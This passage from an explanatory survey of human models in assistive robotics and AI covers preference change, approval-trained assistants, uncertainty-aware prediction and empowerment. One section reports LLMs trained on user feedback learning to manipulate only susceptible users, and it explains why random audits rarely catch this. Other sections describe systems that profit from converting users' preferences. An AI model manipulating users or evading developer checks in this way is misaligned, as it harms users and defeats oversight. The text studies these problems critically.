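The scoring favoured the opaque robot. A team gained 0.5 each time the person and the robot picked the same block and lost 0.5 when they differed, while a taller block added only 0.1. One mismatch therefore lowered the score by more than a whole tower of tall blocks could raise it. The opaque robot picked the same blocks whatever its type, which made it easy to match. The researchers had also given the transparent robot a bonus for revealing its type, so it was not choosing blocks only to get the highest score. The studies show that predictability can matter more than disclosure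 in short tasks. They provide little evidence about people who will work with the same robot for months and would benefit from knowing what it can do.

### Changing how people work and changing what they want

In all these examples, people changed how they pursued their goals. The cook who switched to tomatoes still wanted a high score, and the driver who braked still wanted to get home. A robot can also change what a person wants. For example, someone who rarely thinks about politics may come to care about little else after months of recommendations.

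A model with a fixed hidden goal can't represent a change in what the person wants. The history-conditioned human πᴴ(a | h, θ) can act differently as h grows, so the model may predict the new behaviour perfectly. But θ is the same at every step, so R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) scores the last step by the same standard as the first. The robot has to interpret the new behaviour as a new way of pursuing the old goal, or as evidence about what the person wanted all along.

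Suppose someone chooses sport ten times and then, after a real change of interests, politics ten times. With the Boltzmann numbers used earlier, the two sets of choices cancel out and the robot's belief returns to 0.5. The robot is then completely unsure which the person prefers, even though their preference was clear both before and after the change.

### Which version of the person should the system serve?

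Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let θ change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has a transition rule for the person as well as the world:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

In their framework, θ covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and emotions. An action influences the person if it makes θ develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

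In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He hates this at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every further exposure +100. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at the time, the loss and the gain cancel out after two steps, and over three or more steps it does best to convert him. No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob, who would want the system never to show him such material, and the converted Bob, who would want it always to do so.

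The same inequality, p · g · n > c, applies here, but the changed person now determines how large g is. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that is certain and irreversible. If the changed person can get a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged one, every optimal policy makes the change when the period is long enough.

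Adding θ to the state makes such changes predictable, but it doesn't determine who should judge them or which ones are bad. If the example involved a difficult course that a student hates at first and later values, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers would be the same, but many people would want the change.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
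|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Makes it worthwhile to turn people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all their earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person they would have become without the system | Can't favour improvements on that path, and may still lead to harmful influence |
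| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not change how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Allows influence that brings a quick reward, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | A standard the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the standard |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | May permit only inaction |

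Scoring everything by the person's initial wishes does not remove the incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek dreams of being a poet but never starts writing. An assistant that serves this initial wish encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and finds he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

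Planning only one step ahead doesn't remove the incentive either. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, which gets an immediate click but loses the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead may not choose it. In Bob's case, though, planning further ahead makes it worthwhile to convert him.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, accepts a policy only if

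EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standard of θ. Among the policies that pass, it looks for one that can't be improved by one standard without becoming worse by another. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. But a single version that objects is enough to block a policy, and in Bob's case only inaction is left. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

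### Assistants trained on approval

Training an assistant on users' ratings can lead to manipulation even without an explicit model of how users change. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to target those who were susceptible to manipulation.

An example with invented numbers shows how manipulating only susceptible users can raise an assistant's approval. Suppose 60% of users give an honest reply a thumbs up. A manipulative reply gets one from 90% of susceptible users, who make up 1% of the total, and from 20% of everyone else. Manipulating everybody would reduce approval to about 21%, so an assistant that couldn't tell users apart would learn to be honest. An assistant that can recognise susceptible users from the conversation gets 60.3% by manipulating only them.

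This behaviour raises overall approval only slightly, but training still favours it because approval rises from 60% to 90% in conversations with susceptible users. It is also hard for the developer to notice, because the overall change is so small and a random check of 100 conversations would include, on average, only one with a susceptible user.

The study used simulated users, so its result shows that training can find such a strategy when susceptible users are present. The study did not measure how many real people would respond the same way.

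Dragan's talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* gives two examples of people approving of behaviour that leads to results they would not endorse. Someone with an addiction may want to quit but give better ratings to an assistant that indulges the addiction. And if a little persuasion helps during training, the system may learn that persuasion is good without learning that a lot of it is bad.

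### Forgoing influence, informing people or asking them

The most cautious remedy is to forbid the robot from changing people at all, by requiring that θ develop exactly as it would have without the robot. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy under this requirement was to do nothing. The requirement would also rule out tutors and therapy chatbots, whose purpose is to change people.

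A milder version removes adaptation from the planner's model, so the robot plans as if people will behave the same whatever it does. The robot then has no reason to try to change them, but it will still change them by accident and won't predict the harm. This approach suits short tasks in which people have little time to adapt, and is riskier for a recommender system that someone uses every day.

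A robot limited to giving information could still have most of the useful influence described above. A kitchen agent could say that tomato soup earns double, and a table-clearing robot could say that the bottle is too heavy. People could then check the claim and decide for themselves. This limit would not work for the car at the intersection, which can communicate only by moving.

This rule is also hard to state precisely. In Carroll and colleagues' framework, θ includes beliefs, so telling someone that a restaurant is full changes θ just as converting Bob does. The designer would need to separate legitimate changes in belief from the rest. Banning false statements isn't enough, because the opaque robots influenced people without telling them anything, and a planner that may choose which true facts to mention, and when, will choose the ones that best serve its objective.

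None of the eight objectives includes asking for the person's consent, which would leave the decision to them. Asking takes little effort when the change is to how someone does a task. For example, the kitchen agent could have asked its partner to serve the soup.

When a system might change what someone wants, the timing of consent matters. Once converted, Bob would agree to see conspiracy theories, so the system has to ask before it influences him. But Derek would have agreed in advance to become a poet, and would have regretted it. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction. If the assistant follows her earlier instruction, it overrides what she wants now. If it accepts the later request, it has a reason to persuade her to change her mind. A right to withdraw consent would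 help Derek, as long as the assistant had not also changed his willingness to use it.

Asking for consent is also an action, so a planner that predicts people's answers will choose the wording and timing most likely to get a yes. Consent therefore protects people only if someone other than the planner decides how the robot asks, and if the robot gets no extra reward when people agree.

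## Ways to depend less on the human model

Designers have good reasons not to trust any human model very far, even one improved in response to these failures. People walk to destinations missing from the robot's model, avoid obstacles it can't detect and change their minds halfway. Observing behaviour isn't enough to separate a person's goals from their biases, and planners tend to favour actions whose results the model overestimates. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) add in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* that a robot can refit its model only so far while it works, because it has too little data on each person and would soon overfit.

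If no model is good enough, the robot needs a way to behave sensibly when its model is wrong. Some methods keep the whole model but allow for uncertainty about it, while others do not infer the human's goal at all.

### Measuring how well the model fits

The rationality parameter β usually describes the person, with a low value for someone who chooses almost at random. Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of confidence in the model. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but to a robot that can't detect the spill, they seem to leave the direct path for no reason. Lowering β makes the robot's predictions less definite, as they should be whatever the cause of the unexpected behaviour.

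The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every movement:

b′(β) ∝ b(β) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ; β)

Suppose a person can step towards a goal or away from it, and a step towards it is worth one unit more. The robot considers only β = 3 and β = 0, which start out equally likely.

| What the robot has seen | Probability that β = 3 | Predicted chance that the next step is towards the goal |
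|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Three steps towards the goal | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Then one step away | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Then another step away | 0.06 | 0.53 |

A robot with β fixed at 3 would predict 0.95 in every row. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues also let the probabilities drift back towards equality, so old evidence counts for less.

When the goal is uncertain too, the robot can infer β and the goal together. If the person heads for a place that isn't on the robot's list of possible goals, low values of β become more likely and the predictions spread out. This works less well when a bias makes someone act as if they had a different goal, like the coffee lover who made tea out of habit.

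To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone crossed the same room. The drone rejected any path on which the predicted chance of a collision exceeded 1% at any moment. Checking each moment separately understates the risk over a whole path, though frequent replanning partly compensates. They compared a drone that inferred β with drones that fixed it at 0.05 or 10.

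All three drones did about equally well when people walked straight to a known goal. When people avoided a spill that the drone didn't know about, the drone that inferred β stayed further from them and finished sooner than the others. When people walked to an unknown goal, the drone that inferred β came about as close to them as the others but finished several seconds sooner. However, the two fixed values of β were extremes, and a fixed value in between might have done much better.

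The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, and the model assumes that people don't react to the robot. In a shared workspace, someone who steps aside to let a robot pass doesn't move as the model predicts, so the robot may become more cautious even though the person is cooperating.

### When doubt makes a robot passive

If a robot's predictions are too uncertain, it may rule out every action as unsafe. Suppose a person is equally likely to be in any of 50 places. Each place then has a 2% chance of being occupied, so a robot that avoids any place with more than a 1% chance must avoid all of them. Fisac and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and liveness (the robot's ability to get anything done), and leave the designer to choose the limit. Extra uncertainty had a similar drawback in the off-switch simulations.

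Even more uncertainty about where a person will go can make the robot less cautious. If the person is equally likely to be in any of 200 places, each has a probability of only 0.5%, which is low enough that the robot may enter any of them. This may partly explain why the drone with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people who avoided the spill than the drone that inferred β did.

Faster predictions reduce the delay because the robot can regain its confidence sooner. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) simulate many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor, drawing a goal and a value of β for each. Their system makes predictions 125 times a second, and they report a 300-fold speed-up over equivalent methods on an ordinary processor. Earlier robots of this kind had to move slowly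 while they waited for predictions, and could handle at most two people. Lu and colleagues demonstrated their robot among several people with different destinations.

### Inferring biases along with the goal

A low β indicates that something is wrong with the model but not what. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, have an assistant infer a person's biases and goal together, during a single task. The assistant only gives advice, and the person decides what to do. Writing φ for the biases and aᴿ for the advice, the update is

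b′(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, aᴿ, θ, φ)

The modelled person first picks an action a by the Boltzmann formula, then switches to the advice with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ · [Q(aᴿ) − Q(a)]))

The values Q are the person's own estimates, which their biases may distort, and β₂ sets how reliably they compare the two options.

Suppose half of all people like museums and, independently, half have a distance bias that makes them refuse anything more than 500 metres from their current route. People without this bias accept a museum suggestion 90% of the time if they like museums and 20% if they don't. Someone planning a day trip refuses a museum 800 metres from their route. An assistant that ignores the bias lowers its estimated probability that the person likes museums from 0.5 to 0.11, while one that allows for it lowers the estimate only to 0.38. The second assistant can then suggest a museum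 closer to the route to learn more about the person's tastes, or a stop on the way that brings the first museum within 500 metres of the route.

Like AssistanceZero, the assistant plans with Monte Carlo tree search. Before simulating each future, it draws a goal and a set of biases from its current belief, then simulates how a person with that goal and those biases would respond. The search averages over these draws, so, unlike QMDP, it favours advice that different people would respond to differently, provided the response would improve later advice.

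De Peuter and Kaski tested the assistant only on simulated people. In the day-trip task, which had 100 places to choose from, advice led to significantly better trips from the 18th interaction onwards than either no help or three methods that automated decisions without giving advice. A hybrid assistant that could give advice and also change the trip itself did better still, though the person couldn't stop it from making bad changes. In another task, a simulated manager who over- or underestimated demand decided how much to make of each of three products.

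| Who made the decisions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 123.7 |
| Assistant took over after watching the manager | 165.6 |
| Manager, with advice | 185.5 |
| Assistant that knew the manager's goal | 187.6 |

In both tasks, assistants that assumed a particular bias, or none, did significantly worse than the assistant that inferred the bias. But in the day-trip task, De Peuter and Kaski found only small differences in how accurately the methods inferred people's tastes, and they attribute much of the gain to giving advice, because people usually ignore bad suggestions. The results therefore support giving advice at least as much as inferring biases.

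The assistant's designer has to list the possible biases in advance, and De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when the person's real bias is missing from the list. Their simulated people keep considering advice in the same way, however bad the earlier advice was. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases.

### Planning for a range of people

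A robot can also choose a plan that works for many kinds of people, without finding out exactly which kind it has met. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which a person and a robot repair two devices in the top corners of a small grid. The person has to fetch a part for each device, and then the person and the robot must start the repair at the same moment. The robot also services a third device alone. It doesn't know which repair the person would rather do first.

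What the person does depends on the help they expect, but the robot's plan doesn't exist yet, so You and colleagues first assume that the person controls both players and sees everything either of them sees. They calculate the value of each pair of actions under this assumption. They then remove the person's control over the robot and let the modelled person choose with some randomness, set by a temperature T. A higher T has the same effect as a lower β, and at T = 0 the person takes only the best actions.

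This gives a human policy for each preference, with a small internal memory of what the person has done and seen. Each policy is history-conditioned but stays fixed while the robot plans, so the robot again faces an assistance POMDP. The robot looks for the plan with the best average result over the whole range of behaviour, so "robust" here doesn't mean protected against the worst possible partner.

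Ten people then played eight rounds with each of three robots, in random order. They had 30 steps to finish each round.

| Temperature the robot assumed | Success with simulated people | Success with real people | Time to compute the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 16% | 2 minutes |
| 0.3 | 79% | 81% | 38 minutes |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% | 108 minutes |

People often forgot to pick up a part and had to go back for it. The robot that expected people to take only the best actions had no plan for this and got stuck. None of the ten people chose it as the robot they were most comfortable with. A robot that followed a plan computed jointly for both players did even worse in simulation and never completed the task with people who made errors.

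This is good evidence that a robot should expect mistakes, but weaker evidence of how many to expect. The gap between 81% and 75% is about five rounds out of 80. The simulated people had a temperature of 0.5, which may explain why the robot that assumed this value did best with them. Half of the participants also felt that they and the two better robots had adapted to each other, but the model doesn't represent such adaptation from one round to the next.

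Making a robot robust to unpredictable people can reduce its performance with predictable ones. For example, fetching a tool early might save four seconds if a person works in the usual order and waste six if they don't. If the person follows that order 90% of the time, fetching early saves three seconds on average. A robot that assumes a 50% chance, to allow for more erratic people, calculates an average loss of one second and waits. A robot that planned for the worst case would never fetch the tool early, however reliable its partner was.

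The method also needs a lot of computation for a grid of only 12 squares, and You et al. identify scaling to larger problems as the main difficulty. They consider only good players who make random errors, so the method may not account for someone with a quite different strategy.

### Increasing what the person can do

The robot could instead stop inferring the goal and give the person more influence over what happens. Researchers call this influence empowerment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of a state s as

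E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

A is a sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, S′ is the state it leads to, and the maximum is over all probability distributions for A. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the resulting state, and H is entropy. Subtracting H(S′ | A, s) removes variety that comes from chance. Someone carried to a random room has no empowerment, because their actions don't affect where they end up.

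When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors, A to D. If the person can also stay where they are, opening B and C gives them three possible places, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of empowerment. Opening A and D as well adds nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. To calculate this, the robot doesn't need to know where the person wants to go.

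Du and colleagues multiply this quantity by a weight and add it to the robot's ordinary reward. They tested this on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and only the robot could move the blocks. The table shows how often the person reached their goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
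|---|---|---|
| Infers which of two goals is right | 100% (4.4 steps) | 100% (2.6 steps) |
| Same, but the true goal isn't on the list | 92% (4.5 steps) | 55% (3.3 steps) |
| Infers the goal from all the squares | 90% (4.4 steps) | 50% (2.3 steps) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.2 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |

Goal inference is therefore better when the list of possible goals is short and correct. It failed when the robot put a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, whereas a real person might have pointed or complained.

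Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander with an automatic copilot that couldn't see the landing site. The copilot was trained with a bonus that was a rough substitute for empowerment. From each state, the program simulated ten random series of actions and measured how widely the final positions varied. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus (p < 0.0001). With the bonus, the copilot learned to steady the craft. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented people from landing.

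### Empowerment in larger tasks

Calculating empowerment is hard when there are many possible states. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead measure how much the person's actions affect the future given how they currently behave. They call this effective empowerment:

E(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. Neural networks estimate how likely each later state is with and without knowledge of the person's action, and the robot gets a larger reward when the action makes a bigger difference to these estimates. For example, if an action raises the chance of reaching some state from 0.4 to 0.8, the logarithm of the ratio is one bit.

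Myers and colleagues prove that, when γ is close enough to 1, the person's average reward J satisfies

J ≥ (e/β) · √E(πᴴ, πᴿ)

The theorem depends on much of the human model that the method leaves out. It assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, goals spread evenly over the possible states, and an environment where the person can eventually reach every state. J is an average over those goals, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular person will benefit.

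In the block-moving task, Myers and colleagues' method did about as well as the earlier method with two blocks and much better with five or more. In a cramped Overcooked kitchen, it scored 91 when paired with a behaviour clone, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred rewards. But an assistant that acted at random scored 69, so the result is weak evidence against goal inference in general. The researchers didn't test the method with real people.

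*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to coding assistants, which often begin a suggestion well and then write the wrong function. Because routine code is easy to predict, a programmer typing it has little influence over the outcome. The assistant should therefore write that code and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

To train it, they took existing programs, picked a random point in each and selected the longest continuation that a language model found predictable enough:

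i* = max { i : −log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η }

Tokens are words or pieces of words. The parameter η sets how much uncertainty to allow, and with η = 1, the whole continuation must have a probability above one half. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.4, the first three together have a probability of 0.81 and all four together have 0.32, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

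In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time (p = 0.015). They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. With a simulated programmer, the assistant raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

The method is indirectly linked to empowerment because it doesn't simulate what a programmer could do next. Ellis and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, it computes an approximate upper bound on the empowerment of a piece of text. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that an assistant should stop when it is unsure what comes next.

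### Options that people don't want

Empowerment still requires some model of the human. The block-moving robot needs information about which squares the person can step into, or it could clear a path the person can't use. The method from Myers and colleagues requires observing the person's actions and learning what usually follows them. The coding assistant relies on a language model's predictions of what people write, so it may treat an unusual programmer's real choice as routine.

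Counting options also ignores which ones matter. Suppose a robot can open either a door to the exit or a door to seven empty storerooms. If the person can also stay put, the exit gives them two possible places, or one bit, and the storerooms give them eight, or three bits. The robot therefore opens the storeroom door, even if the person is standing at the exit door.

Using the person's actual behaviour doesn't fully solve this. The mutual information in a state can't exceed the entropy of the person's action there. Someone who always takes the same route to the exit therefore has an effective empowerment of zero, even though they get exactly what they want.

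People also close off options deliberately. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family who decide to have a child and then have fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that protected their options would discourage them from having the child, just as the copilot with too large a bonus prevented people from landing.

Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. In their grid, a robot that had put a block on the true goal could have recovered by switching to empowerment, which would have led it to move the block away. The robot could decide when to switch by using the confidence measure from the drone experiment, since standing still beside a block is unlikely to fit any goal on its list.
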